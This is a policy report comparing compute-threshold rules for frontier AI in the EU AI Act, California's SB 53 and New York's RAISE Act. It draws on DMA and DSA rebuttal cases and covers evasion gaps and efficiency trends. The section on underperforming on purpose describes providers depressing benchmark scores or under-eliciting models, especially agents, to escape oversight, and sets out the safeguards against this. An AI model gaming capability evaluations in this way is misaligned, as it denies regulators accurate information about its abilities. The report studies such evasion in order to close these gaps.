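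The Commission raised an important compute threshold in its guidelines by a factor of ten within three months. This was good news for a company with a model at 5 × 10^22 FLOP, but it also showed that the threshold could change quickly. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, records several other changes and predicts that the guidelines will keep evolving. The Commission cannot change the 10^25 threshold as easily, because that figure is in the Act and changing it requires a delegated act.

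### Compared with a pure capability test

The presumption gives developers more certainty than a law with no compute threshold would. If the AI Act relied only on high-impact capabilities, every developer of a strong model would have to compare it with the best in the world, without agreed tests and often before the model existed. With the presumption, a provider planning to use 3 × 10^25 FLOP knows the extra duties will apply unless the Commission agrees otherwise, and it can budget for them. A provider below the threshold knows it doesn't have to notify the Commission just because its model performs well.

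A developer facing the classified capability test under Order 14409 has less certainty than that, because it cannot look up the pass mark.

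## What has happened under similar presumptions in EU digital law?

There is no public record of the Commission ruling on a rebuttal under the AI Act. The closest precedent is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law that puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", the companies whose platforms businesses use to reach their customers. The Commission applies both laws, and their rules on rebuttal share much of their wording.

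A company is a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the EU market, runs a service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach users, and holds an entrenched position. None of these conditions is a number, so the DMA presumes them from figures. The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (Eighth Chamber, Extended Composition)* (2024), its ruling on TikTok, lists them:

- for impact, EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same service on offer in at least three member states
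- for the gateway, at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU
- for the entrenched position, those user numbers in each of the last three years

A company that meets the thresholds must notify the Commission and can attach arguments against the presumption. The Commission then has 45 working days to accept them, reject them or open a market investigation. Such an investigation takes up to five months, according to *First gatekeepers designated under the EU Digital Markets Act* (2023), a summary by the law firm Clifford Chance.

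### Twelve successful rebuttals

The table gives the known outcomes since the first decisions in September 2023.

| Service | Outcome of the rebuttal | Decision | Time from notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung Internet Browser | Accepted at once | September 2023 | About two months |
| TikTok Ads, X Ads | Accepted at once | 13 May 2024 | 73 days |
| Apple Ads, Apple Maps | Accepted at once | 5 February 2026 | 70 days |
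| iMessage, Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising | Accepted after investigation | February 2024 | About seven months |
| X (the social network) | Accepted after investigation | 16 October 2024 | Seven and a half months |
| TikTok | Rejected | 5 September 2023 | 64 days |

The Commission has accepted seven rebuttals without an investigation and five after one. *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post on the TikTok case, points out that every company that reached an investigation kept its service outside the rules.

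The count of twelve successful rebuttals and one failure probably overstates how often companies succeed. TikTok's failed rebuttal is the only one with a clear public record, but the Commission designated 22 services in September 2023 and may have rejected arguments about some of the others. Companies also choose when to submit a rebuttal. Booking.com's owner, for example, notified its service in March 2024 without one, and the Commission designated it in May.

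A safer comparison includes the services whose owners failed to rebut the presumption or never tried. By the end of 2024, the Commission had designated 23 services that met the DMA's thresholds. Adding the 12 successful rebuttals gives 35 services above the thresholds, of which about a third escaped designation. The DMA, like the AI Act, says that rebuttals succeed "exceptionally", yet the Commission has accepted them quite often. If many models above 10^25 FLOP fall behind the frontier, the Commission could therefore accept rebuttals for them too, despite the same wording in the AI Act.

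The successful arguments were mostly about the service rather than its owner's size. *Digital Markets Act*, the Flemish government agency VLAIO's reprint of the Commission's 2023 announcement, reports that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser did not qualify as gateways despite their user numbers. The Commission gave the same reason for X, TikTok Ads and Apple's two services. Microsoft and Alphabet remained gatekeepers for other services, so in most cases the Commission could accept a rebuttal without exempting the whole company.

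An accepted rebuttal can also be challenged in court. The browser company Opera has sued over the decision not to designate Microsoft's Edge, and the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) listed the case as pending in May. Opera could sue because it knew about the decision, but under the AI Act a rival might never learn that a rebuttal had succeeded, since Article 52 does not require publication.

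### Designation below the thresholds

Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, did not meet the DMA's thresholds. The Commission opened an investigation in September 2023 anyway and designated it nearly eight months later, on 29 April 2024. The European Commission's *Annual report on Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2025) gives Apple's compliance deadline as 4 November 2024, 14 months after the investigation opened.

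In November 2025 the Commission opened two more investigations of this kind, into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. It has since told both companies its preliminary view that it should designate them, according to its Q&A page *What is the Digital Markets Act (DMA)*.

All three services belong to companies that were already gatekeepers. The Commission has not yet used the power to bring in a company that the law did not already cover, as it would have to do to reach a new AI developer with an efficient model. A process this slow could also come too late for AI, because a model can be obsolete within 14 months. The AI Act may allow faster action, because it does not require a market investigation before designation and its duties begin as soon as the provider learns of the decision.

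Services can leave the DMA when their user numbers fall. In March 2024, Meta asked the Commission to release Facebook Marketplace, after taking measures to remove business users from it. The Commission found that fewer than 10,000 business users remained and released the service in April 2025, more than 13 months after the request. An AI provider cannot do the same with a trained model, because the compute used to train it cannot be reduced afterwards.

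### ByteDance v Commission

TikTok's owner, ByteDance, notified the Commission about the service on 3 July 2023, but argued that TikTok was a video-sharing platform rather than a social network, that it had not met the user thresholds for long enough, and that the presumption was wrong in any case. By the time the case reached the General Court, which hears companies' challenges to Commission decisions, ByteDance no longer disputed the numbers. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the threshold.

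The EU General Court therefore had to decide how strong a rebuttal must be. ByteDance argued that doubts, or evidence that looks sufficient at first sight, should be enough to make the Commission open an investigation. The court disagreed. The DMA requires arguments that "manifestly call into question" the presumption. The court read this phrase together with the word "exceptionally" to mean that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in doubt. The company does not have to disprove the presumption conclusively.

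The court was more generous about the kind of evidence, holding that the Commission cannot dismiss an argument merely because it contains no figures, provided it relates directly to one of the presumptions. The Commission must disregard arguments about market definition or efficiencies from a company's conduct.

ByteDance's three main arguments still failed:

- **Impact.** ByteDance said that its EU turnover was low and that its market value came mostly from China. The court found that the Commission had been wrong to call the turnover irrelevant, since a company could use it together with other evidence. But ByteDance had not shown that anything prevented it from using its wealth to strengthen TikTok in Europe.
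- **Gateway.** It said that TikTok was smaller than Facebook and Instagram, had no wider ecosystem of services, and shared many of its users with competitors. The court replied that using several social networks is common and that TikTok had quickly reached half the size of its two rivals. Young users in particular spent more time on it than on other networks.
- **Entrenched position.** ByteDance described TikTok as a challenger whose format Meta and Alphabet had copied in Reels and Shorts. According to CJEU's *Digital Markets Act* (2024), the court's press release, the judges accepted that TikTok was a challenger in 2018 but found that it had strengthened its position since, despite the copies.

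The TikTok case suggests that a company far above the threshold will struggle to rebut the presumption by pointing to stronger competitors. An AI provider would be making much the same argument if it said that its model, trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, trails two rivals.

ByteDance asked for a fast procedure and got its judgment in July 2024, eight months after it sued. In the meantime it had to comply, because the court had refused in February to suspend the designation. It appealed in September 2024 to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, where the Grand Chamber heard the case in May 2026. At the hearing, Courthouse News reported, ByteDance's lawyers said a law meant for entrenched companies was also catching fast-growing challengers. The Commission answered that it had to act before such a platform became untouchable.

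On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi advised the judges to dismiss the appeal. *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, said that a ruling was due in the coming months and that the judges follow such advice in about four out of five cases.

Biondi would keep the "high degree of plausibility" standard. He explains that the arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses", as quoted in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* by the competition law scholar Schrepel (2026). But Biondi also thinks that once a company meets this standard, the Commission cannot reject its arguments without an investigation, even though the DMA provides only that it "may" open one. Schrepel searched 1,061 EU competition judgments for the phrase "high degree of plausibility" and found it only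 in the ByteDance ruling, so a court interpreting the AI Act's rebuttal would have few other cases to turn to.

### How the two rebuttal rules differ

| | DMA, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | The service does not meet the conditions for a gatekeeper, because of the circumstances in which it operates | The model presents no systemic risk, because of its specific characteristics |
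| "Sufficiently substantiated" arguments | Yes | Yes |
| "Exceptionally" | Yes | Yes |
| "Manifestly" | In the law | Only in the Commission's guidelines |
| Investigation of arguable cases | Yes | No such stage |
| Time limit for a first answer | 45 working days | None |
| Main duties while the company waits | Not yet, since they begin six months after designation | Already apply |

The Commission seems to have taken the word "manifestly" in its AI guidelines from the DMA. That may matter in court, because the General Court relied on the word when it set a high standard. Schrepel reports that Biondi calls the General Court's use of "exceptionally" "unfortunate". If the Court of Justice agrees with Biondi, the standard will depend mainly on "manifestly", which Article 52 does not contain, and an AI provider could argue that the guidelines require too much.

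The Commission could reasonably reply that the AI Act sets a higher standard than the DMA. Under the DMA, a company only has to cast enough doubt on the presumption to get an investigation, in which it can still make its full case. Article 52 of the AI Act has no such stage, so it is reasonable to read "demonstrate" there as requiring the full case straight away.

The lack of an investigation stage could hurt providers whose case is good but not obvious. Five of the 12 successful rebuttals under the DMA needed an investigation, and in its investigation of X the Commission gathered evidence from business users and competing networks. For an AI model, the Commission would have to decide based on what the provider submitted or make its own inquiries informally.

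Timing could be a bigger problem. The General Court held that a company cannot present rebuttal evidence in court that it did not give the Commission. According to Schrepel, Biondi goes further and would require companies to submit all such evidence with the notification. If the courts applied that rule to the AI Act, a provider that had to notify before training could rely only on forecasts, even if the finished model turned out to be weak. The provider's right to comment on a draft decision might soften the rule, but no court has said so.

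### The Digital Services Act and Zalando

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on illegal content and other online harms, classifies platforms by number of users, and a platform cannot rebut the classification by showing that its risks are low. A platform with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, is a "very large online platform" and has to assess and reduce the systemic risks it creates.

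In a statement quoted by Courthouse News, the German fashion retailer Zalando said that its "highly curated business model" posed no systemic risk of spreading harmful or illegal content. Under a rule like Article 52(2) of the AI Act, that claim could have been the core of a rebuttal. The DSA gave Zalando no procedure for such a rebuttal, so the company mainly argued about its user count.

Zalando sells its own stock and lets other sellers use its site through a Partner Programme. It argued that only the programme was an online platform and that customers who bought from Zalando itself should not count. heise online's *Classification as VLOP* reports that the company put the relevant number at around 30 million, well below the threshold, while the Commission counted all 83 million, well above it.

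The General Court ruled for the Commission on 3 September 2025. Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando’s EU challenge* explains that the Commission could treat all of Zalando's users as exposed to other sellers' offers because Zalando could not tell which users had seen them. The judges also rejected Zalando's claims that the rules breached legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality. On proportionality, they pointed to the potential of large platforms to help spread dangerous or illegal goods, according to Digital Watch's *CJEU confirms Zalando’s status as very large online platform under DSA*. That reason applies to large platforms in general, regardless of how carefully Zalando chooses its sellers.

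With no rebuttal available, the dispute still went to court, and the meaning of "user" became the main issue. Zalando waited more than two years after its designation for a first judgment, which it said it would appeal. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave room for the same kind of dispute over compute, as the earlier example of the Californian company shows. Zalando lost because it could not separate out the users it wanted to exclude, and a developer that kept no separate records for synthetic data would also be in a weak position. The developer would have one advantage over Zalando, because the state would normally have to prove its case in a suit for penalties.

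Allowing rebuttal does not prevent arguments about counting either. ByteDance began with such an argument, and Apple disputed whether its App Stores for different devices were one service or several. Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that the General Court decided in July 2026 that they were one service.

### Where the analogy breaks down

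User numbers are a more direct measure of gateway status under the DMA than training compute is of capability under the AI Act. A service that reaches 45 million people is to some extent a gateway because it reaches that many, whereas high training compute only makes it likely that a model is capable. One might therefore expect the AI Act's presumption to be wrong more often, and a larger share of rebuttals to deserve to succeed.

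Platforms also last much longer than models. TikTok had been in the EU for five years when the Commission designated it, and the DMA's test covers three years. The seven months spent on Bing or iMessage did little harm because both services would still exist at the end. An AI company may have replaced its model by then, so a successful rebuttal would come too late to save it much work. AI companies have already replaced several generations of models while ByteDance's appeal has been running.

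The evidence also differs. ByteDance and the Commission argued over audited turnover, past user numbers and the time people spent on the app. An AI provider may have only forecasts, and it will usually have run any tests itself. In DMA cases, competitors and business customers have money at stake and can tell the Commission when a company's account is wrong. Few outsiders know enough about an unreleased model to do the same, so the Commission would depend more on its own experts and the scientific panel.

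## Which design is harder to evade?

The EU's rules are harder to avoid for a developer that stays just below the threshold or builds on another company's model. But only the EU's rules let a company benefit from poor test results. Both designs depend on a compute figure that the developer calculates itself, and California doesn't require developers to report it.

The table compares five gaps in coverage. The legal result is the same whether a developer acts to avoid the law or for ordinary business reasons.

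| Gap | EU AI Act | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | RAISE Act, 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run kept just below the threshold | Not covered unless designated | Not covered | Not covered |
| Building on another company's model | Covered if the modification uses more than a third of the original's compute | Probably covered only if the modifier itself uses more than 10^26 | Full duties only for companies that spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models |
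| Distillation | A provider's own small version probably shares the larger model's status; a rival's version does not | Covered only if the small model's own training exceeds 10^26 | Covered above $5 million in compute |
| Compute spent in use | Not counted, but designation is possible | Not counted | Not counted |
| Corporate structure | No revenue test | Affiliates' revenue counts | Spending test instead of a revenue test |

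### Keeping a run below the line

A company that planned to use 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut the run by 5% and stay outside the American laws. Capability rises gradually with compute, so the cut would make hardly any difference to the model. Erben and colleagues consider training compute hard to game because a model trained with less of it is less capable, but that is a good argument only about large cuts.

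SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act count the developer's later training toward the compute threshold, which makes it harder to evade the rules by stopping just short. A company that did so would have to give up most post-training, which is now a large source of improvement. The 2025 RAISE text had a second way to avoid coverage, because it exempted runs above 10^26 that cost $100 million or less.

The EU counts later training too, and a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP can still face designation. The Commission's counting rules are also stricter than those its outside experts proposed. Erben and colleagues would have let providers leave out minor activities that together used less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asked about them, but the Commission's guidelines contain no such exemption. Under the experts' proposal, a provider that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, including 2.3 × 10^24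 on such activities, could have reported 9.7 × 10^24.

The other difference is how to count compute when a company combines several trained models into one large model. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest component. They admitted that this could let a company hide compute, though they saw no evidence that the practice would become common. The European Commission counts the training compute of all the components, so a model built from three models of 8 × 10^24 FLOP each counts as at least 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

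Outsiders can't easily tell whether any developer has stopped short of a threshold on purpose. Epoch places Meta's Movie Gen slightly below 10^25 FLOP, but a limited budget or a shortage of data could also have ended the run there. Epoch's estimates from benchmark scores are also too rough to distinguish a model at 9.9 × 10^25 from one at 1.5 × 10^26. Proof would probably have to come from a company's internal plans or from an employee.

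### Building on another company's model

Thousands of companies adapt published models, and the European Commission does not want to make all of them providers. Under its guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification as likely to have such an effect if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

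Suppose company A trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and company B trains it further. B becomes the provider of the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, which is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If B uses 1.5 × 10^25, it does not become a provider, although that amount alone exceeds the AI Act's threshold for a new model. If B uses 2.5 × 10^25, it does. Because A's model is in the top category, the Commission then presumes that B's model also has high-impact capabilities, and B must notify the Commission.

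When B cannot know or estimate A's compute, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is in the top category and 3.3 × 10^22 if it is not. In the example, B would become a provider with a sixth of the compute. B therefore gains nothing by claiming not to know A's compute, but it has a reason to estimate it on the high side.

The Commission chose a relative test because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same new data. A fixed threshold would have treated the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

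The rule leaves a gap just above 10^25 FLOP. Suppose A trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and B modifies it using another 2.5 × 10^24. The modified model's total is 1.05 × 10^25, but B has used less than a third of A's compute, so the indicative test does not make B the modified model's provider. A does not have to count B's compute either, because only changes made by A or on its behalf are part of its model's lifecycle, so nobody would have to notify the Commission. But the one-third rule is only indicative, and the Commission could still argue that B's changes were significant enough to make it a provider.

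A small modification can also change a model a great deal. DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's compute on post-training, which is a quarter of what it had spent before that stage. If another company had done the same post-training on DeepSeek's base model, it would have stayed below the one-third threshold. The Commission reasons that an original provider cannot be expected to foresee the new risks from a modification above one third, which implies that the original provider should anticipate the risks from smaller ones. That would be difficult for a company that has published its model and no longer controls it.

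*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another outside study for the Joint Research Centre, describes a more direct test. A regulator could compare the behaviour of the original and modified models and treat the modified one as new if it differs enough. This could reveal a model that someone had fine-tuned, with very little compute, to be good at biological weapons. Because the comparison requires extensive testing, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest using measures such as compute as an easier substitute, after experiments to establish how well these predict changes in behaviour. They leave the cut-off to policymakers.

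California and New York have no one-third rule. If company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and company B adds 3.5 × 10^25, the total of 1.25 × 10^26 probably makes the result a frontier model. But neither company has used more than 10^26 operations, so probably neither is a frontier developer. In the EU, B would have the full duties because it used more than one third of A's compute. The 2025 RAISE text would not have covered B either, since B's work would have cost about $25 million on Heim and Koessler's estimate, far below the $100 million that made a company a large developer.

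One EU rule also counts later training done on a provider's behalf as the provider's own, so a company can't avoid responsibility by hiring someone else to do it. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service, the Commission considers control of the model's parameters an important factor in deciding which of them made the change.

### Distillation

Distillation can give a small model much of a large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. The legal question is whether the small model's total should include any of the compute used to train the large one.

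In the EU, the compute used to train a large model does not count toward a small model trained on its outputs, although the compute used to generate those outputs counts unless the data is public. If a rival uses 1 × 10^24 FLOP to generate data with the large model and 3 × 10^24 to train a small model on that data, it reports 4 × 10^24, even if training the large model took 6 × 10^25. The one-third rule doesn't obviously apply either, because the rival has trained its own model rather than altered the large one. The Commission would have to designate the small model to cover it.

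The result may be different when a provider distils its own model. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops "downstream" of a large pre-training run as the same model, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to separate one model from another. On this reading, a small model distilled from one in the top category is also in that category. The provider could reply that the small model is a new model because it was trained from scratch in its own pre-training run. The Commission's guidelines do not resolve the point.

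SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have no rule on distillation, so a frontier developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a distilled model below 10^26 operations. The distillation clause in the 2025 RAISE text covered such models if their compute cost more than $5 million, which would buy about 7 × 10^24 operations at Heim and Koessler's price.

That clause was narrower than it looks, because the main duties still fell only on large developers. A small rival that spent $7 million on distilling someone else's frontier model would have escaped them. The clause would mainly have stopped the largest companies from moving their products to small models outside the law. It would also have been hard to enforce because, as Erben and colleagues point out, it is difficult to establish whether a data set contains AI-written text, let alone which model wrote it.

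### Less compute in training, more in use

A fairly small model that reasons at length before it replies, or produces many answers and picks the best, can perform as well as one that took far more compute to train. None of the laws counts the compute used to run a model.

Erben and colleagues accept this omission because they expect the companies that deploy a model, not its developer, to make these choices. Their argument is less convincing when the developer runs the model as an online service and sets the amount of reasoning itself. The European Commission can respond by designating the model based on its capabilities, but California and New York would need new legislation. The 2025 RAISE text had no rule on the subject.

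Training and use are hard to separate when a model's own output becomes training material. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. A count that left out the search would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the search. The Commission's general principle also covers it, because all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities counts. The state laws count reinforcement learning, which should cover this kind of training, but they don't mention the search.

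A developer can also run several models together, and the EU guidelines have no rule for adding up their compute. Erben and colleagues would not add it up either, arguing that a group of models rarely has abilities that none of its members has. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the opposite, which is one of their reasons for regulating companies. If they are right, every compute threshold for individual models has this gap.

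### Corporate structure

The revenue test in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act includes affiliates' revenue, so a large company cannot avoid the full duties just by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary. The test is weak where a laboratory depends on a large company but is not under its control, because neither act defines control.

The rule on affiliates also applies only to revenue. The compute test is based on how much compute "the person" has used or intends to use. If two related companies each do part of the training, each may stay at or below 10^26 operations. A court could treat them as one developer, especially if one directed the work, but the statutes do not require it to.

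The spending test in the 2025 RAISE text would have been harder to avoid, because a company can postpone selling a model but cannot train one without paying for the chips.

The EU has no revenue test for the top category, and its definition of a provider makes it hard to separate the developer from the seller. A company that commissions a model and sells it under its own name is the provider. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the European market, but a customer sells a product containing the model there, the European Commission treats the customer as the provider. A corporate group can change who is responsible by moving activities between its companies, but somebody remains responsible as long as the model reaches the EU.

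### Does the threat of designation deter evasion?

In principle, designation covers several of these gaps. Whether it deters a developer from using them depends on how likely the Commission is to notice the model and what the developer would lose if it did.

The Commission should easily notice a successful model, because companies advertise their results. It can also receive complaints from businesses that build on a model. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including the training compute, and give it to the AI Office on request. But the AI Act exempts open-source models outside the top category from this duty, so an efficient open model may have no such documentation. The Commission can at least download the model and test it.

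A model that a company uses only internally is harder to find. The guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that only writes code for its developer's own research might meet neither condition.

Assessment then takes time, and the extra duties begin only with the designation. A company that stays below the threshold therefore risks only having to take on those duties later. Because companies release new models every few months, this delay makes designation a weak deterrent. The Commission also has no record of designating models, which makes the threat less credible.

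The EU's rules discourage providers from concealing that a model has crossed the compute threshold much more than they discourage stopping short of it, because a provider that fails to notify the Commission gains no time and risks a fine. In California and New York, a developer that stops short of the threshold does not face even the EU's weaker deterrent.

### Underperforming on purpose

A right of rebuttal tempts EU providers to seek low test scores, because they can leave the top category by showing that their models are weak. The bright lines in SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't create this temptation, because test results have no effect on coverage.

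In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, also written for the Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) describe a way to measure whether a model is among the most advanced. Their method would combine several public benchmarks into a weighted score and compare it with the score of a reference model chosen by the regulator. They consider that a provider might cheat by making the model worse at the tests, or by testing a capable model in a way that does not bring out its abilities.

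They propose several safeguards:

- The regulator prescribes how to run each test, including the instructions to the model and the number of repetitions.
- Providers may not train on the test questions, either to raise or to lower the score. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers could expose those that do.
- The regulator may use hidden questions that providers have never seen.
- If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the method the provider claims to have used, the regulator's result counts.

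The last of these is probably the most useful, because it makes a false result risky without requiring proof of intent. It works less well for agents, whose results depend heavily on the tools and instructions they receive. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that strategic undertesting is easier with agents, and agents now also pose some of the greatest risks.

They also rely on reputation, since customers may avoid a model with poor scores. This discourages a provider from lowering its scores if it publishes the same results it gives the Commission. It does little if the company sells no access to the model, or if the tested version differs from the one customers use, a problem Erben and colleagues raise in their discussion of benchmarks.

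To save costs, the proposal would drop any model that scored below a set level (65% in the study's illustration) on a single common test, without running the remaining tests. This could make cheating easier, because a provider would need only one bad result. The Commission could reduce this risk by keeping the choice of the first test secret or by checking some of the models that drop out.

The study does not bind the Commission, and its safeguards require an existing model. A provider that contests the presumption before training can offer only forecasts of the model's performance, and a deliberately low forecast is hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. The main protection in that case is the duty to notify the Commission again if the finished model performs much better than forecast.

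### Checking a declared run

Erben and colleagues would require providers to estimate compute twice, once from the hardware and once from the model's parameters and data. A regulator could compare the two figures and add a third estimate based on the electricity used. If the figures differed by more than a factor of ten, the regulator would have evidence that something was wrong.

Comparing estimates from the two methods would expose only gross understatement. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a provider that reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run of 1.5 × 10^25 might not stand out. The provider also supplies all the inputs and could falsify them consistently. The Commission's guidelines let providers choose a single method, so the Commission would have to ask for the second estimate.

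Cloud companies' billing records could provide independent evidence of the maximum size of a training run. They are of little use when the developer owns its data centre or belongs to the same group as the cloud company, and a developer could also split its work among several suppliers. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would often need another government or the cloud company to cooperate.

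California has no reported figure to check, so the Attorney General would normally need some other reason to suspect a company before investigating its count. New York's new office could ask for a figure, but only companies that consider themselves large frontier developers will file a disclosure statement.

### Finding an undeclared run

Erben and colleagues suggest looking for unreported training runs first among the few organisations that have enough chips. Cloud companies could identify their largest customers, much as banks must identify theirs to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also map large computing clusters from public announcements, chip sales, energy use and, as a last resort, satellite images. Order 14110 included reporting duties for both clusters and foreign cloud customers. A list of clusters would show which organisations could have trained a large model, but not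 whether they had done so.

A regulator can also estimate compute from benchmark scores, as Epoch does, and investigate models that score unusually well for their declared compute. This check would also flag honest developers who train efficiently, as Epoch's overestimate for Qwen-2.5 72B suggests. It fails in the same cases as the capability tests, because a provider that deliberately lowers its model's scores also makes a false compute figure look more plausible.

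Chips that record their own activity could provide much stronger evidence, but the technology was not ready when Erben and colleagues wrote, and it would need worldwide cooperation. They conclude that comprehensive verification is probably not feasible without new laws or international agreements.

Until then, employees may be the best source of information. They can report an undeclared run, a falsified estimate or an instruction to stop just below the threshold, and the EU's whistleblower directive protects those who report breaches of the AI Act. SB 53's protection covers employees of frontier developers, so an employee who reports that a company has hidden a run above 10^26 operations may first have to show that the run was that large.

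## Which design keeps up better as training becomes more efficient?

The EU's design can adapt more easily, because the European Commission can change the compute threshold and make exceptions to it without a new law. In California and New York, only the legislature can do either. No authority is known to have changed its threshold. The European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, dated 27 July 2026, still sets it at 10^25 FLOP, and the American figure is still the 10^26 operations that President Biden chose in 2023.

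A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways, and both can happen at once. As training methods improve, developers need less compute for the same capability, so strong models fall below the threshold (under-inclusion). As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more developers can afford large runs, so ordinary models rise above it (over-inclusion). Lowering the threshold to catch the efficient models would bring in even more of the ordinary ones.

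Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what the law is for. Erben and colleagues point out that a regulator should raise it as training runs grow if the aim is to learn what the newest models can do, but lower it as methods improve if the aim is to cover every model with a given capability. The AI Act's moving standard fits the first aim. California's aims conflict. SB 53 targets catastrophic risks, which Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) summarises as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Covering every model that can contribute to such harm calls for lowering the threshold over time. But Orrick expects the state's yearly review to keep only the most advanced models in scope, which calls for raising it.

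### How fast efficiency improves

If training becomes 3× more efficient each year, a developer needs a third of the compute to reach the same capability one year later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses this rate, which comes from a 2024 study by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4× a year, and Gundlach and colleagues derived about 3× from the falling prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

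Newer work suggests faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the training methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family differ in size but share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

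e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. The estimates from two of the Llama families are 4× and 5×, but the estimate from the third is 20×, and Ho and colleagues cannot explain the difference. Their full range is from 1×, which would mean no progress, to 50×. The central estimate rose to 9× when they looked at the models with the best training methods of each period instead of the most capable models.

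The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. They measure "catch-up" progress, or how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. The median measurement in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is 16×, well below the figure in the title. The author expects about 20× for the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. One commenter on the full post accepted 16× to 26× as a rate at which the cost of reaching a benchmark score falls, but thought it too high for catch-up progress in algorithms.

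No single estimate of training efficiency gains deserves much weight. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, competitors may catch up more slowly, since a private data set is harder to copy than a published algorithm.

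Efficiency gains may also depend on the size of the training run. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gains to innovations that help more as compute increases. For example, Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* reports that the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is equivalent to a 10× to 50× increase in compute at large scale. A small laboratory may therefore benefit less than the yearly rates suggest.

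### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations, and efficiency then improves by a factor g each year. After t years, another developer can match the model with

C(t) = 10^26 / g^t

operations. This falls to 10^25 when g^t = 10, so t = 1 / log₁₀(g). The table gives the result for four rates. It also shows how long it would take to match a model of 5 × 10^26 operations, about the size of Grok 4, with a run at each threshold.

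| Yearly gain | 10^26 model matched with 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 model matched with 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 model matched with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 0.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 16× | 0.8 years | 0.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 60× | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | 1.0 year |

The calculation assumes that g is constant and the same for small and large runs. It also assumes that later developers know the better methods and use them to save compute. At the frontier, developers have mostly used the savings to train larger models instead, as Erben and colleagues note. "Matching" here means equal capability on average. A model trained with less compute may have the same average score but be worse, or better, at the tasks that worry a regulator.

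Training Grok 3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, well above SB 53's threshold. If efficiency improves by 3× a year, a developer could match it with 6.7 × 10^25 operations by November 2026, 21 months after its release. At 6× a year, 2 × 10^25 would be enough. Either model would fall below SB 53's threshold but still trigger the EU's presumption. At 16× a year, the matching model would need only 3.6 × 10^24 operations and would fall below both thresholds.

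Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which was probably already below California's threshold. Yet GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. The difference is about a typical year's progress at the frontier. Part of it may come from the reasoning GPT-5 does before it replies, which no compute threshold counts.

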